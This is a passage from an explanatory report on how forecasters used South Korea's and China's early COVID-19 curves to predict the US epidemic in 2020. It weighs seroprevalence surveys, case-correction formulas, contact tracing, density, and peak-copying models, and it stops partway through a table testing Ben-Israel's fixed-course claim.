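In the main national survey, *Seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 antibodies in the community* (2022), Kim, Minn and colleagues examined 5,284 blood samples from April to December 2020 and counted five as positive, or 0.09%. Three of the five people already knew they had been infected. Kim and colleagues concluded that hidden infections were rare.

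The sample was too small to show that for the first wave. None of the 1,555 people in the first round, which ended on 19 June, had antibodies. South Korea had confirmed 12,155 cases by then, about one person in 4,300, so even if those were all the infections, a sample of that size would probably have included no one who had been infected. But finding none is also compatible with an infection rate of up to about 0.19%, which would be around 100,000 people, or eight times the confirmed cases. For the whole survey, Kim and colleagues give an interval of 0.09% to 0.10%, which is far too narrow for five positives. A standard calculation gives 0.03% to 0.22%.

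A small study in Daegu suggested otherwise. Song, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *IgG Seroprevalence of COVID-19 among Individuals without a History of the Coronavirus*, tested 198 patients and companions at one hospital, all with no previous COVID-19 diagnosis. Fifteen of them (7.6%) tested positive for antibodies. The same rate across the whole city would mean about 185,000 infections, 27 times the number of confirmed cases.

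False positives could account for all fifteen positive results. Song and colleagues report that their test was negative for 92% of uninfected samples, so it would give about 16 false positives among 198 uninfected people. They may have swapped this figure with the one for infected samples, because 92% is impossible with the 30 uninfected samples they used but would result from detecting 55 of their 60 infected samples. If so, the test was negative for all 30 uninfected samples, but 30 samples are too few to rule out a false positive rate of nearly 10%.

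*Differences in seroprevalence between epicenter and non epicenter* describes a much larger Daegu survey. One antibody test was positive for 1.27% of people there and 0.91% in a province outside the epicentre, which suggests that most of the positives were false. A stricter test found virus-blocking antibodies in only 3 of 3,268 people in Daegu (0.09%). That is lower than the city's confirmed infection rate of 0.28%, so either that test missed some past infections or the sample was unrepresentative.

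Two surveys from early 2021 suggest that South Korea detected a large share of its infections, but far from all. In the Seoul area, *Seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 antibodies during the third wave of COVID-19* found antibodies in 0.51% of samples, about three times the national rate of confirmed infection. Among Daegu health workers, *Prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 antibody in 2935 healthcare workers* found antibodies in twelve people, seven of whom had already been diagnosed. South Korea's detection rate in March 2020 was probably several times that of the United States, but no survey measured it well.

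### Using South Korea as the benchmark

Jagodnik, Ray and colleagues tried to correct other countries' case counts using South Korea's in *Correcting under-reported COVID-19 case numbers* (31 March 2020). They assumed that South Korea tested widely enough for its ratio of deaths to reported cases to be about right. They therefore inferred that a country was missing cases if it had more deaths per reported case than its age structure could explain.

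Their formula was

estimated cases today = projected deaths in 23 days / (age factor × 0.01635)

The 23 days are the average time from infection to death, and 0.01635 is South Korea's ratio of deaths to cases on 28 March. The age factor is the share of a country's population at each age multiplied by the Korean death rate at that age, summed over all ages and divided by the same sum for South Korea. It is 1.07 for the United States and 1.57 for Italy, which has an older population.

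The formula needs deaths that have not happened yet, so they had to forecast them. They fitted one curve to the slowing epidemics of China, Italy and Iran, in which deaths multiply each day by

1 + 0.4169 × e^(−0.07073t)

where t is the number of days along the slowdown. Daily percentage growth halves about every ten days. If a country's growth had not begun to slow, they assumed that it would start the next day.

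The corrected total for the United States was 1,417,635 cases, when 161,807 had been reported. That total implies about 24,800 projected deaths, divided by 1.07 × 0.01635. The correction multiplied the American count by 8.8, Germany's by 3.3 and Spain's by 16.

The American figure implies that 11% of infections had been reported, close to the estimates from the expert survey and from Wu and colleagues. But much of the gap between estimated infections and reported cases came from timing. The formula estimates how many people had been infected by the end of March, including those who would not appear in the case count for about another eleven days. By then the American total was about 490,000, which lowers the ratio of estimated infections to reported cases from 8.8 to about 3.

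The forecast of deaths is another weak point. For a country where deaths were still growing by 33% a day, a slowdown that began a week later than assumed would make the projected deaths, and so the estimated cases, about four times as high. Jagodnik and colleagues acknowledged assuming a best case. They projected more than 80,000 American deaths before new deaths became rare, but the reported total was 336,802 by the end of 2020. The correction was itself an analogue forecast, so American data corrected this way would already include the slowdowns of three other countries before being compared with South Korea's.

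The Korean ratio was also still rising, from 0.9% on 14 March to 1.6% on 28 March and 2.3% by 6 June, because deaths come weeks after positive tests. The American estimate falls to about 1.0 million with the June ratio and rises to 2.6 million with the 14 March ratio. Jagodnik and colleagues compared American deaths projected 23 days ahead with Korean deaths that had already happened, which made the American estimate too high.

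The age factor corrects for the age of the population but not for the age of the people infected. Jagodnik and colleagues assumed that infection was equally likely at every age, but South Korea's death rate was low partly because many of its patients were young. Dividing American deaths by that low rate therefore still overestimates cases.

The estimate is too low if American doctors missed some COVID-19 deaths, and too high if crowding in hospitals killed patients who would have lived in South Korea. If South Korea also missed infections, the formula gives only the number of cases that Korean-style testing would have found. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths* compares American infections with deaths divided by 0.0068, a death rate for all infections. Dividing the same 24,800 deaths by that rate gives 3.6 million infections.

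The American count was far too low, as the correction indicated, but the correction could not establish by how much. Multiplying the whole curve by an uncertain number also does little to help a forecaster who mainly needs growth rates.

### Deaths, admissions and other measures

A forecaster can also replace reported cases with a measure that depends less on testing. The delays below are approximate.

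| Measure | Delay after infection | Main problem in comparing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | 11 days | How many people get tested, and who |
| Test positivity | 11 days | Who gets tested |
| Hospital admissions | 11 days | Rules on whom to admit, and free beds |
| Deaths | 23 days | Age of the infected, quality of care, missed deaths |
| Excess mortality | 23 days, plus weeks for registration | Changes in other causes of death |

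Death counts are much more complete than case counts. *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic* estimates 404,214 American COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020, of which 336,802, about five in six, were reported. But deaths appear 23 days after infection, and if infections double every five days, they multiply 24-fold in that time. South Korea also had too few deaths by mid-March for a reliable daily curve.

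Deaths are still useful for checking whether growth in cases is real. Between 14 March and 5 April, reported American cases rose about 125-fold and deaths 177-fold. Wider testing can't have created the American surge if deaths were growing even faster.

Because of the delay, those deaths reflect infections from about 20 February to 13 March, which would have been growing at 0.235 a day. Reported cases grew at 0.30 a day in early March, which leaves about a fifth of their growth to wider testing, compared with about half on the estimates of Perkins and colleagues. The true share may lie between the two, because doctors without tests probably missed some of the earliest deaths, which would make deaths appear to grow faster than they did.

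Hospital admissions arrive about as soon as reported cases and depend less on who can get a test, so they are probably the best early measure within one country. They are harder to compare across countries, because a health system that admits people with mild illness to isolate them will record far more admissions per infection than one that sends them home.

Excess mortality, the number of deaths above what is normal for the time of year, can be measured without tests. It is the best check on whether a country has missed COVID-19 deaths, but it comes too late for an early forecast. *Estimating the early death toll of COVID-19 in the United States* (Weinberger, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) was posted on 29 April, when South Korea's first wave had been over for weeks.

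Positivity works best alongside the case count. If cases rise while positivity holds steady or climbs, as in the United States from March to April, infections are probably rising too. If positivity falls instead, wider testing may explain the rise in cases. In mid-March a forecaster could have made this check daily with public figures, although some states did not yet reliably report negative tests.

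## Checking whether policy, outbreak pattern and population density carry over

The American curve will bend as South Korea's did only if whatever lowered R in South Korea also lowers it in the United States, about as far and as fast. Corrected case counts do not show whether this will happen, but a forecaster can assess it by listing the likely causes of the Korean decline and checking whether each one was present in the United States in March 2020.

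### What bent the Korean curve

South Korea never had a national lockdown, and its government began a stronger national distancing campaign only on 22 March. By then cases had been falling for about three weeks, according to *Response to COVID-19 in South Korea and implications for lifting stringent interventions*. The curve must therefore have bent mostly because of what happened in February, when officials searched the Shincheonji church for infected members and isolated the people they found, and much of the public stopped moving around.

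*Epidemiological characteristics of a COVID-19 outbreak caused by religious activities in Daegu* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes the search. The church's Daegu premises closed on 18 February, the day patient 31 tested positive, and the city obtained a list of the 1,001 people who had attended the two services. Officials telephoned them the next day, and 90 of the 605 who answered reported symptoms. A week later the city was testing members without symptoms, and it had assigned 3,000 civil servants to check twice a day that 9,336 members were staying at home. Some members hid their membership or refused tests, and the church's list left people out. Even so, 10,220 of 10,471 members had taken a test by 9 March. Of the 9,651 who had their results, 43% were infected.

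Finding and isolating more than 4,000 infected people must have prevented many further infections. But the search also directly affected the curve, as the KCDC cautioned at the time. Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute the fall in members' cases after early March to the end of this screening, and note that cases among other residents kept rising. South Korea's curve therefore flattened partly because a testing campaign ended, and the United States had no equivalent campaign.

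The other large change was that people moved around less. Park, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Potential Role of Social Distancing in Mitigating Spread of Coronavirus Disease*, counted passengers boarding trains in Daegu and Seoul. Soon after Daegu's first case, the number fell by about 80% in Daegu and 50% in Seoul. Daegu's government had recommended staying indoors, but the national health agency did not recommend distancing until 29 February, so much of the drop was voluntary.

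Park and colleagues then worked backwards from reported cases to estimate when people had caught the virus. In Daegu, R fell below 1 about a week after the first case, while in Seoul it stayed close to 1 until at least 10 March. R was correlated with passenger numbers (0.93 in Daegu and 0.76 in Seoul), but testing and isolation were expanding in the same weeks, so the correlation cannot show which of these changes lowered R.

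By 16 March, Daegu had 6,083 of South Korea's 8,236 cases and Seoul had 248, so the national decline was mostly Daegu's. A forecaster who applied the national curve to Chicago or Los Angeles was in effect assuming that those cities would follow Daegu. Seoul, where movement fell less and small outbreaks never quite died out, may have been the better guide.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Review and Modeling Analysis of Mitigation Measures for Coronavirus Disease*, estimated the combined effect of all of South Korea's measures. In their model, R started at 3.24 and had fallen by 35% by 26 February, 50% by 28 February and 90% by 2 March. They also calculated what would have happened if R had stopped falling earlier.

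| Reduction in R after 28 February | Resulting R | Infections by 15 May |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (estimate of what happened) | 0.3 | 10,991 (reported cases) |
| 70% | about 1 | 82,000 |
| 50% | 1.6 | more than 1.7 million |

A country that achieved more than half of the Korean reduction could still have ended up with over a hundred times as many infections. Expecting American measures to work roughly as well as Korean ones was therefore not enough to support a forecast. The 90% figure is also probably too high, because the model was fitted to reported cases, so the drop in cases when the church screening ended appears as a fall in transmission.

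The reduction also did not last. In *Analyzing the effects of social distancing on the COVID-19 pandemic in Korea*, Choi and Ki (2020) estimated R at 3.53 in late February, 0.45 from mid-March to late April, and 2.69 in the first half of May, when an outbreak spread through Seoul's nightclubs. None of these studies can show how much each measure contributed.

### Tracing, isolation and the law behind them

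Korean contact tracers checked patients' interviews against phone locations, card payments, security cameras and medical records, according to *Genomic investigation of the coronavirus disease-2019 outbreak in the Republic of Korea*. Close contacts had to quarantine for 14 days, and health workers checked on them twice a day. Breaking quarantine could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

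The legal basis was the Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act. *COVID-19 Responses of South Korea as Hybrids of Governance Modes* explains that an amended version gave the KCDC the central role in a pandemic. The agency had also gained staff and training after 2015, when an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in South Korea.

South Korean tracers followed 59,073 contacts of 5,706 patients, about ten each, between 20 January and 27 March 2020. But contacts of individual patients made up only 10% of all the country's cases up to mid-July, while clusters such as the church, hospitals and a call centre made up 66%. The 10% probably understates the effect of tracing, because it doesn't include the infections prevented when contacts stayed at home. The best-known part of the system, software that could reconstruct a patient's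 movements in ten minutes, started on 29 March, a month after the peak, so it cannot have caused the bend in the curve.

American health departments traced contacts too. In Salt Lake County, Utah, tracers identified 922 direct contacts of 184 patients between March and May, about five each, according to *Coronavirus Disease Contact Tracing Outcomes and Cost, Salt Lake County, Utah, USA*. Tracing was harder when there were many cases. *COVID-19 Case Investigation and Contact Tracing in the US, 2020* covers 74,185 cases in 14 places. Health departments interviewed 59% of these people, and only 33% named any contacts. A rural department with 40 cases got contacts from every patient, while a suburban one with nearly 9,000 cases got them from 7%.

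The speed of case interviews was also a problem. Spencer, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 Case Investigation and Contact Tracing Efforts from Health Departments*, found that the median department interviewed 57% of patients within a day of receiving the case report. That figure is from June and July 2020, after departments had had months to hire and train people, so the share was probably lower in March.

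The United States federal government issued no national stay-at-home order and left the decision to states, counties and cities. Qeadan and colleagues describe the result in Utah, where Salt Lake City told its residents to stay at home but had no power over people who commuted in from elsewhere.

### One church and many introductions

South Korea's strategy suited an outbreak in which most infected people belonged to one church, because contact tracers could work from its membership list. The church accounted for 61% of the country's cases by 16 March, and still for 39% of the 13,479 cases by 13 July. In the United States, the virus arrived many times and in many places, among people who were otherwise unconnected.

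Geneticists can estimate the number of arrivals because the virus picks up small mutations as it spreads, and samples descended from the same arrival share mutations that distinguish them from other samples. *Genomic epidemiology of the Los Angeles COVID-19 outbreak* compared 286 samples from Los Angeles County with 3,809 from around the world and identified 145 separate introductions by late June. Most appeared in only one sample, but one led to a cluster of 58. *Introductions and early spread of SARS-CoV-2 in the New York City area* (Gonzalez-Reiche et al., 2020) found repeated introductions from Europe and from other parts of the United States.

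Early containment in the United States sometimes worked. Worobey and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence of SARS-CoV-2 in Europe and North America*, found that health officials stamped out the first introductions on the West Coast and that later ones started the major outbreaks. Travel rules had targeted China. According to Schuchat, air arrivals from China fell by 86% between January and February, but 139,305 travellers came from Italy in February and 1.74 million from the Schengen area as a whole. Passengers from nine Nile cruises brought 101 infections home to 18 states, which nearly doubled the number of known American cases.

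Large gatherings then spread the virus further. In the last week of February, more than a million people attended Mardi Gras in Louisiana, about 175 attended a professional conference in Boston, and more than 100 attended a funeral in Albany, Georgia. Cases later rose in all three places. These were clusters too, but nobody recognised them in time to test everyone who attended.

Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave*, simulated how air travel and commuting carried the virus around the world. They estimated that California had reached ten new infections a day by the week of 19 January, and New York by the week of 2 February, though either date could be off by weeks. By 8 March, American testing had found about 9 in every 1,000 infections, with a plausible range of 1 to 35.

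If 9 in 1,000 infections were reported, the roughly 550 cases reported at the time imply about 60,000 infections. Tracing ten contacts for each would have meant finding 600,000 people, ten times as many as South Korea traced in more than two months. Javan, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the undetected emergence of COVID-19 in the US*, calculated that a US county with just one reported case by 16 March had, on average, a 71% chance of an undetected epidemic.

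### A national curve made of local ones

Because the virus took hold at different times in different places, the American curve was a sum of local curves that were out of step. The national growth rate at any moment is an average of the local ones, weighted by each place's share of new cases:

national growth rate = (share₁ × growth rate₁) + (share₂ × growth rate₂) + …

The largest outbreak dominates the national figure, whatever is happening elsewhere. If one region starts with 1,000 new cases a day and they halve every ten days, while another starts with 100 and they double every ten days, the combined daily total falls from 1,100 to 700 in the first ten days, even though the second outbreak is growing.

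| | Day 0 | Day 10 | Day 20 | Day 30 | Day 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking region | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 125 | 63 |
| Growing region | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| National total | 1,100 | 700 | 650 | 925 | 1,663 |

For more than two weeks, the national curve falls much as South Korea's did. It then rises, even though nothing changes in either region.

American cases were already growing at different rates in different places in early April. Bialek and colleagues list cases by state for 31 March and 7 April, with New York City separate. New York City, the rest of New York state and New Jersey had half of all American cases on 31 March. Over the next week, their combined total grew at a rate that would double it every 7.2 days, compared with 5.9 days for the rest of the country. Individual states differed more, with Louisiana's count tripling that week and Minnesota's growing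 by two-thirds.

In the first half of April, most of the country had barely begun its epidemic. *Counties with High COVID-19 Incidence* reports that only 359 counties, or 11.4%, had more than 100 new cases per 100,000 people in that period. *What Is the Impact of Early and Subsequent Epidemic Characteristics* reports that the worst-affected area then moved from the East to the centre of the country. North Dakota had 31 reported cases per 100,000 people on 7 April and 11,445 by 11 December.

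South Korea's curve could not show this pattern because one region produced most of the country's cases. A forecaster can do better by giving each state its own day zero, forecasting each one separately and adding up the results. This accounts for the different start dates, but each forecast still assumes that R will fall in that state as it did in the reference country, which did not happen in Utah.

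### Grafting South Korea's R onto the American epidemic

Liu, Song and colleagues (2020), in *How many COVID-19 cases could have been prevented in the US*, explicitly assumed that US measures worked as well as South Korea's or China's from a chosen date, and calculated how many cases the United States would then have had. They estimated that control as effective as South Korea's would have prevented 99.96% of the final total if it had started on 10 March, and 73% if it had started on 1 April.

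They first estimated each country's R for every day from its reported cases:

R(t) = new cases on day t / Σ w(s) × (new cases s days earlier)

Here w(s) is the share of transmissions in which the second person falls ill s days after the first, and the sum runs over all earlier days. After smoothing R over seven days, they took the American value for the day before the chosen date and found the last day on which South Korea had the same value. From there they replaced the American R with the Korean values that followed, and ran the formula forwards to get each day's new cases:

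new cases on day t = R(t) × Σ w(s) × (new cases s days earlier)

Finally, they compared the result with the actual American total on 8 April, and with a final total of about 1,156,000 that they got by extending the trend in American R. The last column below follows from their figures.

| Korean-style control from | Cases prevented by 8 April | Final cases prevented | Final cases remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
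| 10 March | 99.89% | 99.96% | about 420 |
| 17 March | 99.18% | 99.69% | about 3,500 |
| 24 March | about 15% | 61.01% | about 451,000 |
| 1 April | 41.11% | 73.06% | about 311,000 |

This counterfactual calculates what would have happened under conditions that did not occur, so no later case count can prove the result right or wrong. A forecast made on 10 March would have needed an estimate of how likely the United States was to match South Korea's control. Liu, Song and colleagues instead assumed that it did, and called the assumption an oversimplification. The percentages in the third column also depend on a final total that they meant only as a reference value, and the actual American count had passed that total by mid-May.

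The figure for 10 March is too low. It gives the United States about 420 cases in the entire epidemic, but the WHO had listed 987 by 12 March. The error probably arises because the calculation applies the change in R to reported cases, which trail infections by about 11 days. Most people whose cases were reported before 21 March had already caught the virus by the 10th, so a policy starting that day could not have prevented those infections. The WHO had counted 10,442 American cases by 20 March, so a more realistic minimum is above 10,000, roughly 25 times the study's figure.

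The two estimates of Korean R show the same delay. Park and colleagues estimated R by date of infection and found that it fell below 1 in Daegu around 25 February. Liu, Song and colleagues estimated it from reported cases and found that it fell below 1 nationwide on 8 March. For reported cases in the United States to follow the Korean path from 10 March, Americans would have had to change their behaviour by about 28 February, when only a few dozen infections had been detected in the country.

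The row for 24 March is stranger because it implies that starting Korean-style control then would have prevented fewer cases than starting it eight days later. The row has clear errors. The paper prints its date as 24 February and gives a percentage for 8 April that does not match the case count. But the final percentage does match its count, and the matching rule can make an earlier start appear less effective even without a misprint.

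The rule starts the United States at whichever point of the Korean decline has the same R, rather than starting South Korea's measures on the chosen date. In the WHO's figures, American cases quadrupled between 20 and 24 March, partly because of late reports. That corresponds to an R of about 4, higher than the study's figure of 3.34 for the start of South Korea's outbreak, so a forecast that joins the Korean decline on 24 March has to follow all of it. Over the following week American R was about 2, so a forecast that joins on 1 April starts further down the decline.

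For example, suppose R in the reference country goes 4, 3, 2, 1 and then stays at 0.5, changing once per generation of infections. The target has 100 new cases and an R of 4. If the graft starts now, the next generations have 300, 600, 600, 300 and 150 cases, and so on, for a total of 2,100. Suppose instead that R drops to 2 at once without the graft, giving generations of 200 and 400 cases before the graft starts. The next value in the reference country's sequence is 1, so the following generations have 400, 200 and 100 cases, and so on, for a total of 1,400. Acting later appears to reduce cases only because the earlier graft replaced a real R of 2 with a borrowed R of 3.

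The study's percentages for single dates therefore deserve little trust. They depend on the American R on one day, much as the Utah forecast depended on one Korean daily count. The Korean values are also uncertain, because testing was expanding quickly in late February. The study's general point, that early action prevents far more cases, does not depend on applying Korean values to the United States, because a week's delay multiplies cases by almost six when they double every 2.8 days.

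### Population density

Population density alone does not explain why the United States had a worse epidemic than South Korea. People in crowded places meet more people, but South Korea is the more crowded country, with about 520 people per square kilometre compared with about 36 in the United States.

Case rates in American states do not consistently rise with population density either. The table combines the rates Bialek and colleagues reported for 7 April with approximate densities, calculated from population and land area. The Korean rate is for 31 March.

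| Place | People per square kilometre | Reported cases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | 10,800 | 915 |
| District of Columbia | 4,400 | 172 |
| South Korea | 520 | 19 |
| New Jersey | 470 | 499 |
| Rhode Island | 390 | 134 |
| California | 100 | 40 |
| Louisiana | 40 | 349 |
| Minnesota | 27 | 21 |

New Jersey is about as dense as South Korea but had 26 times its rate of reported cases. Louisiana had twice the rate of the District of Columbia despite having about a hundredth of its density. Testing differed between states, but not by enough to explain these differences in case rates. In late March, New York state outside the city had run about three times as many tests per person as the country as a whole, while reported case rates across the continental United States differed 44-fold.

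Average density is a poor measure of how people live, because it counts empty land. A better one is the density around the average person, which weights each area by its share of the population:

lived density = Σ (share of population in area × density of area)

New York state averages about 160 people per square kilometre. But 43% of its people live in New York City, where the density is about 10,800, and the rest live at an average density of about 92. The state's population-weighted density is therefore 0.43 × 10,800 + 0.57 × 92, or about 4,700. A forecaster who used the statewide average of 160 would have thought the state less crowded than South Korea.

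Local population density does not explain where South Korea's cases were concentrated. Almost a fifth of South Koreans live in Seoul, which at about 16,000 people per square kilometre is denser than New York City. By 16 March, Seoul had 2.6 reported cases per 100,000 people, while Daegu, with about a sixth of Seoul's density, had 253. Where the virus first entered a large, close-knit group mattered far more than how dense the city was.

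City size and travel links are better predictors of when an epidemic starts. Davis and colleagues ranked the mainland American states by when they passed 100 reported cases, and compared that ranking with their rankings by air traffic and by population. They did the same for 30 European countries. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

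| Ranking compared with the order of outbreaks | American states | European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Air travel | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Population | 0.68 | 0.46 |

A correlation of 0.66 means that in about 83% of pairs, the place with more air traffic reached 100 cases first. Places with large populations attract more flights and may have more contacts per person, and Davis and colleagues could not separate those effects. They also compared when outbreaks began, not how large they became.

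New York City combined all of these conditions. Schuchat lists its dense boroughs, apartment buildings, mass transit, three major airports with more than a million passengers a week, and 1.6 million daily commuters into Manhattan. Indoor crowding can be severe anywhere. The COVID-19 rate in New York's state prison system was about seven times the statewide rate, a difference unrelated to population density outside the prisons.

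Some of the highest rates in the country were in sparsely populated places. Dougherty County in rural Georgia, where the funeral took place, reached 1,630 cases per 100,000 people. *COVID-19 Emergence and Social and Health Determinants in Colorado* found that the state's highest rate on 8 April was in Eagle County, a mountain county that includes the ski resort of Vail, with 718 cases per 100,000 compared with 109 statewide. North Dakota, which has about four people per square kilometre, had one of the highest rates in the country by December.

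Density may still have sped up New York's outbreak. CDC reports suggest it as a possible cause but do not measure its effect. But a forecaster who scaled South Korea's curve down because Americans live further apart would have lowered a forecast that was already too low.

### Borders, households and masks

South Korea is nearly an island for travel purposes, since its only land border is the fortified one with North Korea. Qeadan and colleagues thought this isolation limited how far its experience applied to the United States, although they used it for one of their two forecasts. But South Korea never closed its borders completely, according to *Keeping Low Reproductive Number Despite the Rebound Population Mobility in Korea*, and the Daegu outbreak grew from infections that had already entered the country.

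Geography probably mattered more once local cases were rare. In the two weeks before 8 May, 82% of new Korean cases came from abroad, and officials could find and quarantine infected travellers on arrival. American airport screening achieved much less. By 21 April, officials had screened about 268,000 returning travellers and confirmed 14 cases among them.

The contrast is sharpest for forecasts of a single state, because people cross state lines freely. Davis and colleagues estimated that 69% of the infections brought into California by the end of April, and 78% of those brought into Texas, came from within the United States. Even a state that controlled its own outbreak as well as South Korea did would have kept receiving infections from other states.

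Household size explains little, since the average household had about 2.3 people in South Korea and 2.5 in the United States. Unusual living arrangements, which national averages don't show, mattered locally. Kim, Lee and colleagues describe a group of apartment buildings in Daegu with 46 cases, all of them church members. The city then found 64 residential complexes where at least ten members lived.

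Masks are a more plausible difference. Many South Koreans already wore them against dust storms, and the MERS outbreak had made them more acceptable. In surveys cited by Kim, Oh and colleagues, the share of people who said they always wore a mask outside rose from 63% in late February to 94% in mid-March. The CDC did not recommend face coverings for the American public until 3 April. But the surveys relied on self-reports and did not measure how much masks reduced transmission. R in South Korea was above 3 in late February, even though most people reported wearing masks. Wearing them outdoors would have done little to prevent transmission within a congregation that sat side by side on the floor.

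## Predicting the peak and the end from countries that had already peaked

Forecasters also used other countries' epidemics to predict when cases would peak and when the epidemic would end. This is riskier than copying another country's growth for a week or two. Daily cases peak when their growth rate falls to zero, and while cases in the target country are still rising quickly, its own data give little idea of when that will happen. The forecaster has to take the peak date, and everything after it, from the reference country.

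### China's curve applied to South Korea

South Korea was a country whose outbreak others tried to forecast before it became a reference for forecasting elsewhere. China's outbreak had peaked in February 2020, and *Understanding Epidemic Data and Statistics* (Hoseinpour Dehkordi, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2020) found that Korean cases at first grew at nearly the same rate as China's had.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *The prediction for development of COVID-19 in global major epidemic areas*, measured how quickly the growth rate of new cases had fallen in China. The rate fell by 2.20 percentage points a day in Hubei and by 3.87 in the rest of the country. They applied both figures to South Korea, which had 5,766 cases on 5 March, and added a slower fall of 1.50 points as a pessimistic scenario. Each scenario also limited how fast new cases could shrink.

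| Scenario | Daily fall in growth rate | Fastest shrinkage | Korean total, 9 March | Korean total, 31 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China outside Hubei | 3.87 points | 30% a day | 7,323 | 8,541 |
| Hubei | 2.20 points | 20% a day | 7,589 | 10,695 |
| Pessimistic | 1.50 points | 5% a day | 7,811 | 20,198 |
| Reported | | | 7,382 | about 11,500 |

The paper's summary puts South Korea's total at about 20,000 cases, which is the pessimistic scenario's figure for 31 May. The total was levelling off at about 9,000 in late March and reached about 11,500 by the end of May, so that forecast was about 75% too high. The Hubei scenario was only 7% too low, and Zheng and colleagues reported that South Korea had followed that scenario from April onwards.

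The forecasters could not have known in March which scenario to trust. They tested the forecasts on four days of data, and by 9 March the three scenarios' totals for South Korea were still within 7% of each other. The scenario based on China outside Hubei turned out to be the closest, but its final total was about 25% too low. Italy shows more clearly that an early match does not make a later forecast reliable. The Hubei scenario predicted 7,374 Italian cases on 9 March, and the country reported 7,375. It also predicted 49,802 cases by 31 May, but Italy had more than 80,000 by 26 March.

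The Korean scenarios differ mostly in what happens after the peak. If new cases shrink by 20% a day, later cases will total four times the current day's count, and if they shrink by 5% a day, later cases will total 19 times that count. A forecaster who has data only from before the peak has to guess this rate.

### China's curve applied to the United States

In *COVID-19 infection and recovery in various countries*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2020) used Chinese outbreaks to forecast the American one, with data up to 22 March. They fitted an SEIR model, which adds a group of exposed but not yet infectious people to the SIR model, to data from Hubei and three Chinese cities. They then assumed that the American outbreak would develop like Shanghai's or like Hubei's, and estimated its size from the relationship between population and total cases in the Chinese regions.

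The Shanghai version predicted 110,000 total American infections, and the Hubei version predicted 740,000. Cases would peak 10 to 31 days after 22 March, and the outbreak would last 35 to 80 days, ending by 10 June at the latest. Zhang and colleagues warned that the uncertainty was very high.

The model was fitted to confirmed infections, so reported cases are a fair test of its predictions. The American total passed the lower predicted figure within a week and the upper one around 19 April. Daily cases levelled off in the first half of April, within the predicted window, but they did not then fall away, and the total was about two million by 10 June. The same approach predicted that South Korea's outbreak would be well controlled around 26 April, which was about right, since the country was then reporting about ten new cases a day.

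Huang, Qiao and Tung (2020), in *A data-driven model for predicting the course of COVID-19 epidemic*, took only the shape of the curve from China. They found that daily cases there roughly followed a bell curve, for which

growth rate = (peak date − today) / σ²

where σ measures the width of the bell. The growth rate falls in a straight line, so a forecaster can extend the line to zero and read off the peak date. They used a similar straight line, the logarithm of new cases divided by recoveries, to predict when the number of people still ill would peak. On China's data up to 11 February this gave the correct date, 18 February, a week ahead.

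To forecast the final total, Huang and colleagues also assumed that daily cases would follow a symmetrical bell curve, with half of all cases coming before the peak. The United States had 308,850 cases on 5 April, and they expected daily cases to peak about two days later, when the total would be 354,375. They doubled that figure to forecast 708,750 cases for the whole epidemic. The reported total passed this forecast around 18 April.

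The error came from the doubling. If the decline takes k times as long as the rise, and both sides are otherwise bell-shaped, then

final total = total at the peak × (1 + k)

The total doubles if k is 1 and quadruples if k is 3. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that the real curve probably had a long tail but expected few cases in it.

South Korea had already shown that the tail could matter. Its bell curve, with a peak on 3 March and a σ of 4.5 days, puts new cases near zero by about 17 March, but the country was still reporting about 100 a day at the end of the month. Doubling the cumulative total for 3 March nevertheless gives 9,624, close to the 9,786 cases reported by 31 March. Doubling the total for 29 February, the other candidate for the peak, gives only 5,862.

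By mid-April, Tung was predicting about a million American cases in total, with new cases close to zero by the first week of June if distancing continued, according to *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*, an article KQED republished from the medical news site STAT. The total passed a million before the end of April.

### Only finished epidemics have a peak to copy

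All these forecasts took their peaks from China because its outbreak had already peaked. In March 2020 only China and South Korea had large outbreaks that were clearly past their peak, and both had brought cases down unusually fast. Countries where the epidemic would last longer had not yet peaked, so they could not be in the sample.

Suppose ten countries have outbreaks that start together and peak after 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 22 weeks. The average is 13 weeks. A forecaster who looks at the end of week 8 sees only the peaks at 4, 6 and 8 weeks, which average 6. The data are accurate, but the estimate is less than half the true average because it leaves out the seven countries that have not yet peaked.

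Statisticians call this problem censoring. They usually handle it by keeping the outbreaks that haven't peaked and treating the time each has lasted so far as a minimum time to peak. In the example, seven of the ten outbreaks have lasted more than 8 weeks without peaking, so the typical outbreak must take longer than that to peak. This rules out 6 weeks as a typical figure, though it doesn't give a peak date.

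The end of an epidemic is even harder to predict this way than the peak, because fewer countries have reached it. A count near zero may also be only a lull between two waves, and nobody could tell the difference from a few months of data.

The countries whose outbreaks peaked and ended quickly had also taken unusual measures. China had locked down Hubei, and South Korea had tested nearly everyone in the church at the centre of its outbreak. Forecasters who copied their peaks assumed that American measures would work as quickly. The eight-country model also produced its least accurate American forecast when it used China as its reference country.

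### Claims of a fixed course

Some people went further and concluded from the early peaks that every epidemic of the virus follows the same timetable. Isaac Ben-Israel, a retired Israeli general with a doctorate covering mathematics, physics and philosophy, said in April that the spread peaks after about 40 days and declines to almost zero after 70, Asia Times reported.

Ben-Israel (2020), in *The end of exponential growth*, began with Israel, where daily cases had peaked at about 700 around the 41st day after the first patient and then declined. He found a similar rise and fall in Italy, which had locked down, and in Sweden, which had not. In a typical country, each day's new cases were at first about 30% of the running total, but fell below 10% after six weeks and below 5% a week later. He accepted that a lockdown reduces spread, but argued that closing the economy was unnecessary because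 cases also declined without one. He wanted Israel to keep masks, more testing and a ban on large gatherings. He suggested that the climate or a natural lifespan of the virus might explain the pattern, but did not claim to know the cause.

South Korea and the United States offer an unusually clean test, because both found their first patient around 20 January.

| | Predicted | South Korea | United States |
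|---|---|---|---|
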